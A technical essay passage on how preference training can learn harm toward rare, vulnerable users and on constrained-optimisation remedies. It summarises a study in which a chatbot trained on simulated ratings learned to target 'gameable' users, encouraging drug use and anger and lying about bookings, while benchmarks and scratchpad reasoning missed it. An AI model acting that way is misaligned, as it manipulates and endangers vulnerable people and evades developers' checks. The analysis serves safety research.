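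In each round, the current model replied to simulated users, and a second model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, then trained the model on both sets with KTO. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings levelled off. GPT-4o-mini separately judged how harmful the replies were.

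The experiments used four settings. In one, a booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. In another, users asked whether to try something risky, such as skipping their medication, and in a third they asked political questions. The fourth, "therapy-talk", is the closest to a crisis conversation. Its users described problems such as drug use, gambling or violent urges, and many wanted permission to carry on. None of its 12 topics was suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania.

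The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. When every user rewarded harm, it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take a small hit before a critic's visit, and it confirmed restaurant reservations that did not exist. Harmful behavior also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

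### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to do harm, so the team divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who rewarded such encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. For conversations about overspending, for example, the team told the rating model that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and that any other user wanted to hear the opposite.

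The chatbot saw a short "memory" note about each user but not those instructions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

After training the model with 2% gameable users, the team tested it on two versions of a restaurant owner who wanted help with his anger after shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. In the version with a note that he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model offered to help him do that. In the version with a note that he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

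The paper gives the harm rates for the 2% condition only as a chart, but it does print the average ratings from each group.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The model trained with 2% gameable users pleased both groups more than the original model did. The model trained only on gameable users treated everyone as gameable, and the other users hated it. When 98% of users rewarded good advice, a model could therefore gain from harmful encouragement only by limiting it to the gameable ones. In a talk about the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) said that the model treated the other 98% appropriately, or much as it had before training.

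The average rating, with gameable users weighted at 2%, rose from 6.74 to 7.13, so a developer who watched only that average would have seen an improvement. Gameable users contributed only about a ninth of the rise.

The effect of the share's size is less clear. The team's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, reports that harm to gameable users barely changed with their share of the population. But gameable users' ratings rose only about half as far in the 2% condition as when every user was gameable, which suggests that the model had not learned to please them as thoroughly. The 2024 version of the paper also reported that the effect showed little sign of weakening below 2%. The published version omits this claim, so the claim is weak support for extrapolating to a share like 0.05%.

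### How the model told users apart

A note that calls someone gullible is an unusually convenient cue, so the team ran further experiments with different cues to find out whether the model needed it. Half of the users in these experiments were gameable. In one experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target gameable users even faster than with the original notes. The team suggests that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

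Other versions had no note. The model could learn from clear differences in the users' first messages, but had difficulty when the differences were subtle and it had only one turn. It did better with a second turn because it could use the user's response. In the two hardest versions, one of which gave both groups identical first messages, about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

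When a model is unsure who it is talking to, the rarity of gameable users can protect them. Compared with the original model in the table, the indiscriminately harmful one gained 4.3 points from gameable users and lost 5.4 from the others. By this rough measure, a harmful reply raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a very slight hint is enough to pass that threshold. If 2% are, the model needs a cue about 60 times as common among gameable users as among the rest, and at 0.05%, it needs one about 2,500 times as common.

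Some people in a crisis would supply such a cue themselves, for example by telling a chatbot that they are both a god and a prophet, which few healthy users do. But the message would also have to indicate that the person will reward agreement, and not everyone in a crisis rewards it.

The model also needs enough examples to learn from. The blog post argues that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share. In a round of 2,000 conversations, 2% would be 40 and 0.05% would be one. A company with a million rated conversations would have 500 even at 0.05%, so a large chatbot provider might get enough examples more easily than a research team.

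Gameable users' effective share of the training examples in this experiment may also have been higher than 2%. The published algorithm ranks all of a round's conversations together and trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Gameable users gave much lower ratings at first, so their conversations could easily have been over-represented in the bottom sixteenth. If all of their conversations had been in that group, they would have made up 32% of the thumbs-down examples.

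### Safety data and a judge model

The team tried two remedies, apparently in settings where every user was gameable. The first was to mix general safety data from the public datasets HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF into each round of training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data.

This failure is less surprising if the model can distinguish the two kinds of data. It can then learn to refuse the dangerous requests in the safety datasets and still encourage a user who wants to relapse, because the two behaviors don't conflict. Examples of good replies to the gameable users would have directly countered the harmful behavior, but the team did not test this.

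The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried a yes-or-no question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point harm score. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about reservations, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it told a user who was worried about subtitles at a film festival that watching several subtitled films can be tiring. The judge often missed this subtler behavior.

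According to the blog post, the judge in therapy-talk caught most harmful conversations and was rejecting almost all of them by the end of training. The model still became harmful. The team attributes this to users giving slightly higher ratings to mildly validating replies that the judge considered acceptable, from which the model extrapolated to much worse ones. If that is right, removing every harmful example from a preference dataset is not enough. A developer would also have to make sure that the slightly worse of the acceptable replies do not consistently get better ratings. That is much harder to check, particularly in conversations about delusions, where a reply can validate a belief a little without obviously doing harm.

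### Standard tests missed the change

The team also ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on the trained models. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, only gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
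| Therapy-talk with HH-RLHF data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The one trained with added safety data scored much better, although it was still harmful in therapy-talk. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The benchmarks missed the problem because nothing in their prompts resembles a gameable user, so they did not trigger the behavior the model showed with such users. The prompts are quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences for the model to complete. In the comments under the blog post, a member of the team guessed that adding the notes about gullible users to the benchmark prompts would make the scores much worse.

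Written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. The team asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user's dependence, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but the model advised against it in only one of 20 attempts.

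### The study does not test an average KL safeguard

KTO contains an average KL divergence, but it does not use it in the same way as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In KTO, the value of an approved reply is proportional to

σ( β [ ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − z ] )

where z is the KL divergence averaged over all the prompts in the dataset, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains. Training increases this value by making the reply more likely. The average z is a baseline against which the method judges the reply, and training does not try to reduce it. The restraint comes mainly from the curve σ, which flattens as the reply moves further above the baseline.

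The appendix lists β = 0.1 for most runs, which makes the restraint weak. Raising the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to 90% gives a log-ratio of 4.5 nats. If the baseline z is near zero, the pull towards that reply is then still 95% as strong as it was at the start. It falls to half only when the reply is about 45 million times as likely as under the reference model. A change from 1% to 90% among 2% of users would add only about 0.08 nats to z.

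The paper does not state which model served as the reference in each round. In *KTO*-style training the reference is usually fixed, as in *MR-Align* (2025), which uses the method to improve factual accuracy, but a developer running repeated rounds could instead use the previous round's model. Suppose that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward is strong enough to multiply the odds of a harmful reply by e (about 2.7). With a fixed reference, a rate of 1% rises to 2.7% and stays there. If the reference is updated every round, the odds multiply again each time and the rate reaches 60% after five rounds, although the KL measured in any one round would still be modest.

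The reported experiments do not test an average KL safeguard, because the team did not report comparing several values of β or measuring the divergence for gameable users separately. The closest comparison is an early version of the experiment that used expert iteration, in which the model imitates the best-rated replies without a reference model. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable. So the reference term in KTO evidently did not prevent targeted harm at the strength used, but a stronger one might have.

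### Why the result fits the cancellation of frequency

The 2% result is roughly what one would expect if the optimum does not depend on how common gameable users are. The ratings favored harmful replies to these users, and the notes let the model treat them separately. Under these conditions, the incentive to harm them remains even when they are a small share of users.

The common conversations in this experiment rewarded good advice, so any spillover from them should have made the model safer with gameable users. The experiment is therefore not evidence that agreeable habits spill over from common conversations into rare ones. Spillover of good advice may be one reason gameable users' ratings rose only half as far as they could have. Another may be that the team kept the version of the model with the highest overall rating, and gameable users contributed very little to that rating.

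In other runs in the study, behavior did spread between settings. After training only on advice about risky actions, the model also lied about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7. The effect was inconsistent, since training on bookings slightly lowered ratings from gameable therapy users. These runs rewarded harmful behavior throughout, so they provide little evidence about whether harmless agreeableness in everyday conversations can worsen replies to someone in a crisis.

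### How far the result carries over to real chatbots

The experiments' biggest weakness is that no real people rated the replies. A language model played each user, instructed on what that user wanted, so the study assumes that some people reward harmful encouragement and tests how training responds to their ratings. The assumption is plausible because Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality. But real ratings are sparser and less consistent than the simulated ones, which would probably make targeting harder to learn.

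The models were also small, and as of late 2026 they are old. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

This study also differs from the case of crisis conversations because a type of user was rare, rather than a subject. All of the therapy-talk users discussed serious problems, whereas a real training mix consists mostly of ordinary requests. The study's 2% share is also 40 times the illustrative crisis share of 0.05%.

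The result is most relevant to companies that train on their own users' ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge a reply, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn what works on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators, though in lower-stakes tasks.

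*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. This supports the idea that a few ratings can have a large effect, but the harm was deliberate and not confined to a vulnerable group. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. Repeating the 2% experiment with a current model and real ratings would provide much stronger evidence, but it would be hard to do ethically, because the model would have to give harmful encouragement to real people before they could rate it.

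## Constraints that must hold in each conversation or type of conversation

A developer can set a separate limit for crisis conversations so that ordinary ones don't hide failures in them. This per-context constraint can apply to a whole type of conversation, to each conversation, or to every reply. Stricter versions protect users better, but they are harder to meet, and a model is more likely to meet them in unhelpful ways.

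### Three strengths of limit

Let G be a defined group of conversations, such as those in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts. From weakest to strictest, the limits are:

- on the group average: E_{x∈G} E_{y∼π} c(x, y) ≤ d
- on each conversation: E_{y∼π} c(x, y) ≤ d for every x in G
- on every reply: c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in G and every y the model might give

Suppose a harmful reply counts as 1 and any other reply as 0, and d is 5%. Nine in ten disclosures are direct, and the rest are indirect, such as a user's remark that their family would manage better without them. Disclosures make up 0.05% of the training mix, and the model gives no harmful replies in other conversations.

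| Model | Harmful replies to direct disclosures | Harmful replies to indirect disclosures | Group average | Strictest limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | only an overall average of 0.001 |
| B | 1% | 40% | 4.9% | group average |
| C | 1% | 1% | 1% | each conversation |
| D | none | none | none | every reply |

Model B has the original problem on a smaller scale, because indirect disclosures are rare within their group. The developer could split the group again, but only after noticing that the two kinds of disclosure differ.

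If costs can be negative, safety compensation can occur even within one conversation. If a model's responses to the same message have a cost of −10 two-thirds of the time and +5 one-third of the time, their average cost is −5.

Each separate limit also has its own multiplier λ. In the earlier tabular example, a shared λ left 17% of crisis replies harmful. A separate 1% limit for crisis conversations would hold the harmful-reply rate there at 1%, however rare those conversations were.

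### Limits for types of harm

In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) apply a limit to each category of harm, using a variant of DPO that gives each one its own safety margin, which adapts during training. They argue that most methods reduce safety to one score, which can produce a model that looks safe on average but stays relatively unsafe in a few categories.

How much this helps someone in a crisis depends on the categories. *Safe RLHF*, for example, has no category for delusions, so setting a separate limit for each of its categories would still leave delusions without one.

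A developer could also enforce a group limit without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* estimates λ from a small set of calibration prompts, then uses r − λc to choose among replies from a frozen model. It uses one λ for all prompts and warns that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between calibration and deployment. As a precaution, it suggests resampling the calibration prompts many times and choosing a λ near the top of the resulting range. That would not help if the calibration set contained no crisis prompts, because no resample would contain one either. Calibrating a second λ on crisis prompts alone would solve this if the system could recognise crises in deployment.

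### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues aim for the strictest limit, on every reply. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces c with max(c, 0), so a very safe reply earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. In their two-prompt example, this changes the average cost from −2.5 to +2.5. Training maximises

E[r] − λ E[max(c, 0)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Penalizing unsafe replies with a weight λ is provably equivalent to imposing the strict limit if λ can grow without bound, since any unsafe reply would then make the penalty arbitrarily large.

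In each training step, the model replies to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the replies. The algorithm then splits the batch. Replies with a cost of zero or less contribute only their reward objective, L_r. Unsafe replies contribute

( L_r − λ L_c ) / (1 + λ)

where L_c is the corresponding objective for cost. The split is necessary because the underlying algorithm, PPO, measures whether a reply is better or worse than expected. A reply can have a lower cost than expected and still be unsafe, so rectifying L_c directly would not work.

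The algorithm averages these contributions over the batch, updates the model and then updates λ:

λ_(t+1) = min{ λ_t + α · (batch average of max(c, 0)), λ_max }

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this λ never falls. Safe replies to ordinary prompts therefore cannot weaken the penalty once it has risen.

The team compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that applies DPO in separate stages for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

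| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
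| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced the largest share of safe replies on both models without making them less helpful. The cost model's percentages probably overstate RePO's safety, because the same cost model guided its training. GPT-4's ratings are a better check, and they also favour RePO by a wide margin. The two sets of ratings come from largely different prompts, so the gap between the cost model's 96% and GPT-4's 72% does not measure how far RePO exploited the cost model. Still, GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe, so RePO did not come close to enforcing a limit on every reply. For Alpaca-7B, the two rival models were published versions that the team had not trained itself, so that comparison is less controlled.

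The split also means that cost stops mattering once it falls to zero. A mildly validating reply with a cost of −0.1 gets no penalty, and training will favour it if its reward is slightly higher than the alternative's. Williams and colleagues suspected that their therapy chatbot had extrapolated from small preferences like this to much worse advice.

### How frequency weighting returns

Rectification stops good results in some conversations from offsetting violations in others, but at any finite λ the penalty is still an average over the training mix. In a tabular model with a fixed λ, the share of crisis conversations cancels out of the optimal policy, as it does with the KL penalty. If β = 1 and harmful replies have a reward advantage of 4 and an unweighted penalty of 5, λ = 0.8 is enough to keep them at their reference rate.

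But RePO's λ is not fixed, and the average determines how quickly it rises. Suppose only crisis replies are unsafe, p = 0.0005, and α = 0.04 (an assumed value). Even if the model reached its new optimum after every update, λ would take about 200,000 updates to rise from 0 to 0.8. If 2% of ordinary replies also had a cost of 5, it would take about 200 updates. Users in crisis would be better protected if the model also failed in common conversations, because those failures raise the λ that all conversations share.

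With shared parameters, the rarity of crisis conversations matters even when λ is fixed. In the earlier one-parameter model, suppose raising θ also adds 5θ to the cost in crisis conversations. Keeping θ at zero would then require a λ of about 200 at p = 0.001 and about 400 at p = 0.0005.

RePO's practical algorithm could not apply that much pressure. It divides by 1 + λ, so the weight on an unsafe reply's cost approaches 1 as λ grows. Apart from fixed scale factors, one unsafe reply in a batch of 1,024 therefore never has much more than a thousandth of the influence on an update.

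Rectification also makes a cost model's false alarms more damaging, because negative scores elsewhere no longer offset them. Pandit and colleagues identify one cause of these errors in Safe RLHF, whose cost model learns from both safety labels and rankings. Five replies to a prompt give five labels but ten pairwise comparisons, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. In their constructed example, a reply labelled safe gets a positive cost only because other replies are safer.

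Their own cost model avoids this problem because it is trained only on labels. But the labels mark a reply as unsafe if it contains information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, whatever the user's intent. A warm reply that confirms a delusion may contain no such information, so a model trained on these labels could easily fail to flag it.

### Excluding harmful replies altogether

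*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the strict limit and gives every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity. The optimal policy is then the usual one, except that unsafe replies have zero probability and the probabilities of the remaining replies are rescaled to sum to one.

They also show that a finite penalty is enough to keep the harmful rate below any chosen level h. The penalty C, subtracted from the reward of every unsafe reply, must be at least

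(r_max − r_min) + β ln[ (1 − δ)/δ ] + β ln[ (1 − h)/h ]

where δ is the lowest probability that the reference model gives to safe replies in any conversation. With rewards that span 4 points, β = 1 and h = 1%, C is 4 if the reference model is always at least 99% safe and 10.8 if it is only 10% safe in some conversations. The frequency of those conversations does not appear in the formula. For a tabular model, then, a limit on each conversation does not require a huge penalty, as long as each conversation occurs in training and the cost model recognises the harm.

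SafeDPO approximates this optimum by editing the preference pairs. It keeps a pair if the preferred reply is safe, reverses it if only the rejected reply is safe, and discards it if both are unsafe. It then trains with the DPO loss, optionally adding a margin that pushes safe and unsafe replies further apart. The main dataset had about 27,000 training pairs. A random sample of that size at p = 0.0005 would include only about 13 crisis pairs. If the model that wrote the replies usually affirmed delusions, many of those pairs would contain two harmful replies. SafeDPO would discard them, so the conversations most in need of correction would not influence training.

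Even the remaining pairs may not move the model towards the optimum. *Suan* (2026), a paper on DPO-style safety training, notes that the update depends on the difference between the gradients for the two replies, so it can make the preferred reply less likely.

In the main tests, about 97% of SafeDPO's replies were safe according to a cost model and 100% according to GPT-4. SafeDPO's advantage over Safe RLHF, which limits harm on average, was much smaller when human annotators judged the replies. On 100 test questions, they gave SafeDPO a safety score of 0.943 and Safe RLHF a score of 0.932.

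The strict limit also caused more unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 safe prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. But it gave harmless replies to all 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF.

Refusing to help a person in crisis is a more serious failure than refusing someone who asks about a game. The theory assumes that the reference model always gives safe replies some minimum probability, and Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a model can always refuse. But if the cost model treats an abrupt refusal as safe, a chatbot that turned away everyone who mentioned suicide would satisfy the limit. To prevent that, the developer would have to count such refusals as harmful in a crisis. The assumption would then no longer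 be mild, because the reference model would have to be able to reply well.

### Enforcing the limit while the model writes

A developer can check each reply as the model generates it, without changing the model. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present InferenceGuard, which gives every reply a fixed harm budget and subtracts a harm score for each new piece of text. Scores cannot be negative, so a caring final paragraph cannot make up for a dangerous first one. The method generates several possible continuations at a time, keeps the most promising, and gives a very large penalty to any that exhaust the budget.

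They prove that the best policy under this scheme stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can achieve a finite cost. The practical search does not always find such a reply. On test prompts from a public safety dataset, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, and 100% did with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. Alternatives that added λ times the cost to the search score often had a reasonable average cost, but they exceeded the budget on some replies and were needlessly cautious on others.

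InferenceGuard checks each reply as it is generated, so the rarity of crisis conversations does not weaken the limit. Rarity can still make the models that do the checking less accurate. One version uses a critic, a small network that predicts from a partial reply whether the finished one will stay within the budget. Ji and colleagues trained it on replies to prompts from the same safety dataset. A critic or cost model trained on few conversations about delusions may well make most of its mistakes there, and the guarantee covers only the harm that the cost model detects.

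### A limit on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose a limit that needs no general measure of harm. For each prompt in which a user expresses a false belief, tuning must not make the model more likely to agree:

E_{y∼π} A(x, y) ≤ E_{y∼π_ref} A(x, y)

Here A is 1 if the reply agrees with the belief and 0 otherwise. The reference model always satisfies this limit, so the limit is always feasible.

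Many policies would satisfy it, including one that learned nothing from tuning. Their Theorem 6 identifies the one closest in KL to the ordinary tuned model, which preserves as much of the tuning as possible. A developer would obtain it by training on the corrected reward r(x, y) − λ(x) A(x, y), where, in the notation used here,

λ(x) = max{ 0, β ln( m₁/m₀ ) }

As before, m₁ is the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies, and m₀ is its average over other replies. If tuning would not increase agreement, λ(x) is zero, so the correction has no effect.

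In the newsreader example at β = 1, the correction is ln(e²/e¹), or 1 point, which lowers the rate of affirmation from 23% back to 10%. In the harder version, where one affirming reply in ten was enthusiastic and scored far above the rest, the correction at β = 0.5 is 1.85 points.

In that version, the correction subtracts the same amount from every affirming reply, so it does not change which of them the tuned model is more likely to give. Affirmation stays at 10%, but the most enthusiastic kind grows from 10% to 99% of affirming replies. If enthusiastic affirmation does more damage, users could be worse off even though the limit holds exactly.

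The theorem applies prompt by prompt, but Shapira and colleagues doubt that developers could use it that way. Calculating a separate λ(x) for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, and the values might generalise poorly to new prompts. They therefore also derive a version with a single λ, which limits average agreement over all false-belief prompts.

With a single λ, prompts are again weighted by how common they are. Suppose 99% of these prompts express ordinary misconceptions, with 20% agreement in the reference model and a reward advantage of 0.5 for agreeing. The other 1% express delusions, with 10% agreement and an advantage of 4. At β = 1, a λ of about 0.54 keeps average agreement at its original level, but agreement with delusions still rises from 10% to 78%. A developer could avoid this by calculating a separate λ for delusions.

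For each prompt, either version requires the developer to know whether the user has expressed a false belief and which replies agree with it, and to sample enough reference replies to estimate m₁ and m₀. If the reference model agrees with the false belief 1% of the time, a sample of 128 replies has a 28% chance of containing no agreement.

Detecting agreement is difficult because a reply can endorse a belief through tone or selective emphasis, and training may increase the kinds of agreement the detector misses. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing replies, the reference rate is 1%, and the reward advantage is 4 at β = 1, the measured rate would stay at 0.9% while the true rate rose to about 6%. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

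### A stronger KL penalty in crises

A simpler option is to let β depend on the conversation. The optimum keeps its usual form, with β(x) in place of β, so a developer could raise the penalty in crisis conversations without limiting learning in others. The developer would need a way to recognise a crisis, but not a way to judge the reply.

The benefit depends entirely on whether the reference model behaves better than a model tuned on the reward alone would. The first column below repeats the earlier example, in which the reference model replies harmfully 1% of the time and the reward is 4 points higher for harmful replies. In the second column, the reference model replies harmfully 90% of the time and the reward is 4 points higher for safe replies.

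| β in crisis conversations | Harmful replies: good reference, bad reward | Harmful replies: bad reference, good reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 86% |

Raising β from 1 to 4 nearly eliminates the damage in the first case but prevents most of the improvement in the second. The limit on agreement has a similar weakness, since a model that affirmed a delusion 90% of the time before tuning may continue to do so. An absolute limit, such as 5% harmful replies in each conversation, would require the model to improve, but it relies on a cost model to identify harmful replies.

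A reference model can also lack good replies. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reply with zero probability under the reference model cannot gain any under a KL penalty. A very low probability has nearly the same effect. If only one in a million reference replies handles a crisis well, raising that share to half requires a reward advantage of about 14 points at β = 1 and 55 points at β = 4. Before strengthening the penalty, a developer should test the reference model in crisis conversations and, if necessary, fine-tune it on replies written by clinicians.

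A larger β also protects only partly against habits that spread from ordinary conversations. In the original one-parameter model at p = 0.001, raising β in crisis conversations from 1 to 4 cuts their KL from 41 nats to about 25. Cutting the KL to 1 nat would take a β of about 60, because the penalty influences the shared parameter in proportion to p times β.

Some methods already vary β between examples, but they do so to improve general performance. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses β separately for each preference pair. It estimates how the model would behave if it had been trained with a slightly lower or higher β, and lowers β if that would separate the preferred reply from the rejected one more clearly. The method needs no extra model runs and outperformed ordinary DPO on general chatbot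 benchmarks. In crisis conversations, however, it could weaken the penalty when annotators had preferred the affirming reply and the model had learned that preference well.

*GuirlVG* (2025), on models that locate elements of a screen, multiplies β by the reply's reward as a fraction of the maximum possible. This gave a 1.8% gain over the best fixed β. The replies with the highest scores get the strongest penalty, which might help when a reward model overrates affirmation but would penalize excellent replies just as much. A learned reward model also has no natural zero or maximum from which to calculate the fraction. Neither method accounts for how much harm a bad reply could do, so a developer would have to add that information.

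## Objectives built on the worst group or the worst outcomes

To set a separate limit on harm in crisis conversations, the developer must decide how much harm to allow. Worst-case objectives avoid that decision by training hardest on whichever group of conversations or share of outcomes currently scores worst. A small group can then have as much influence as a large one. But if annotators or users liked the harmful replies, the objective does not count those replies as bad outcomes and can make them more common.

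### Training on the worst-performing group

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all preference pairs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019 on image recognition, divides the data into groups and minimises the loss of the worst one:

min_π max_g L_g(π)

L_g is the average loss within group g, so it does not depend on the group's share of the data. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about financial regulation, group DRO greatly improves accuracy for the worst group but slightly lowers average accuracy.

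An early application to preference tuning came from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.) Each group has a weight w_g, and the weights sum to one. At each step, the algorithm draws a random preference pair and updates the weight of its group:

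w_g ← w_g · exp( η · (N/N_g) · loss )

Here η is a step size, N is the number of pairs in the dataset and N_g is the number in the group. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then multiplies the pair's gradient by w_g · N/N_g and updates the model. Groups with high losses gain weight, and the factor N/N_g compensates for drawing pairs from small groups less often.

If the model can treat every conversation separately, none of this changes the policy that training reaches. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the usual optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, is also optimal for the worst-group version of the KL-penalized objective. In the earlier example where harmful replies had a 4-point reward advantage, the harmful rate would still be 36%.

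The weights matter when conversations share parameters. In the earlier one-parameter model, raising θ improves ordinary conversations but produces a large KL in crises, so the crisis group always has the worst score. Optimizing only for the worst group would therefore give θ = 0, which protects crisis replies completely but prevents any improvement elsewhere. For this reason, Ramesh and colleagues also propose a mixture that puts weight χ on the worst group and 1 − χ on the average. The table uses this mixture with p = 0.001 and β = 1.

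| χ | Best θ | KL in crisis conversations | Reward minus penalty in ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 41 nats | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 11 nats | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.33 nats | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 nats | 0 |

The trade-off is this severe only because the model has a single parameter. Since the crisis group is always the worst here, a fixed weight chosen in advance would have the same effect as an adaptive one. Adaptive weights are more useful when the developer doesn't know which group will do worst.

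### The experiment with five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey questions about politics, religion, media and other topics. The groups were respondents in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. For each question, the preferred reply was the country's most common answer and the rejected reply was another answer picked at random. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst group than the standard version, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups.

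The experiment provides little evidence about rarity. The smallest group, China, made up 12% of the data, over 200 times the illustrative crisis share. The two groups whose weights rose during training were apparently Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. The method helped them because their answers were harder for the model to predict.

In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, the robust method was slightly better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. Its advantage was larger when the groups also differed in difficulty. *TPO* (2026) extends this kind of robust training to a hierarchical framework, also intended for diverse user populations and deployment settings.

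### When the crisis labels favour validation

Reducing the crisis group's loss makes the model agree more closely with that group's labels, so if the annotators preferred validation, the model becomes more validating.

In the earlier newsreader example, annotators prefer the reply that affirms the user's delusion in 73% of comparisons. At β = 1, the DPO loss on these comparisons depends on the tuned model as follows.

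| Tuned model | Affirming replies | Loss on these comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the belief more often than the reference model | 3.9% | 1.04 |
| Same as the reference model | 10% | 0.69 |
| Fits the labels | 23% | 0.58 |

If the crisis labels wrongly favor replies that go along with delusions, the safest model has the highest loss on those comparisons. If tuning on other conversations happened to make the model better at questioning delusions, group DRO would give the crisis group more weight and reverse the improvement. Ordinary DPO would reverse it more slowly because these comparisons are rare. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of distributionally robust DPO. A developer would therefore need to have clinicians check the crisis labels before giving them more influence.

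Even with correct labels, the crisis group may not get the most weight. Suppose clinicians agree on the better crisis reply 90% of the time, while annotators of an ordinary group, such as jokes, split 60–40. No model can get the average loss on jokes below 0.673. The average loss on the crisis group falls to that level once the model gives the clinicians' majority choice a probability of 51%, and from then on jokes are the worst group. Loss measures how hard the labels are to predict, so a group with noisy labels can get most of the weight even if mistakes there are harmless.

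The developer also has to know which conversations belong to the crisis group. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this requirement by using a classifier to find the groups. The classifier sorts replies into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, and the model is then trained to earn a high reward with little difference between the groups. The method outperformed standard reinforcement learning in general assistant and summarisation tasks. But with only two groups, crisis conversations would be a tiny part of either group, so their failures would barely affect its average.

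### Conditional value at risk

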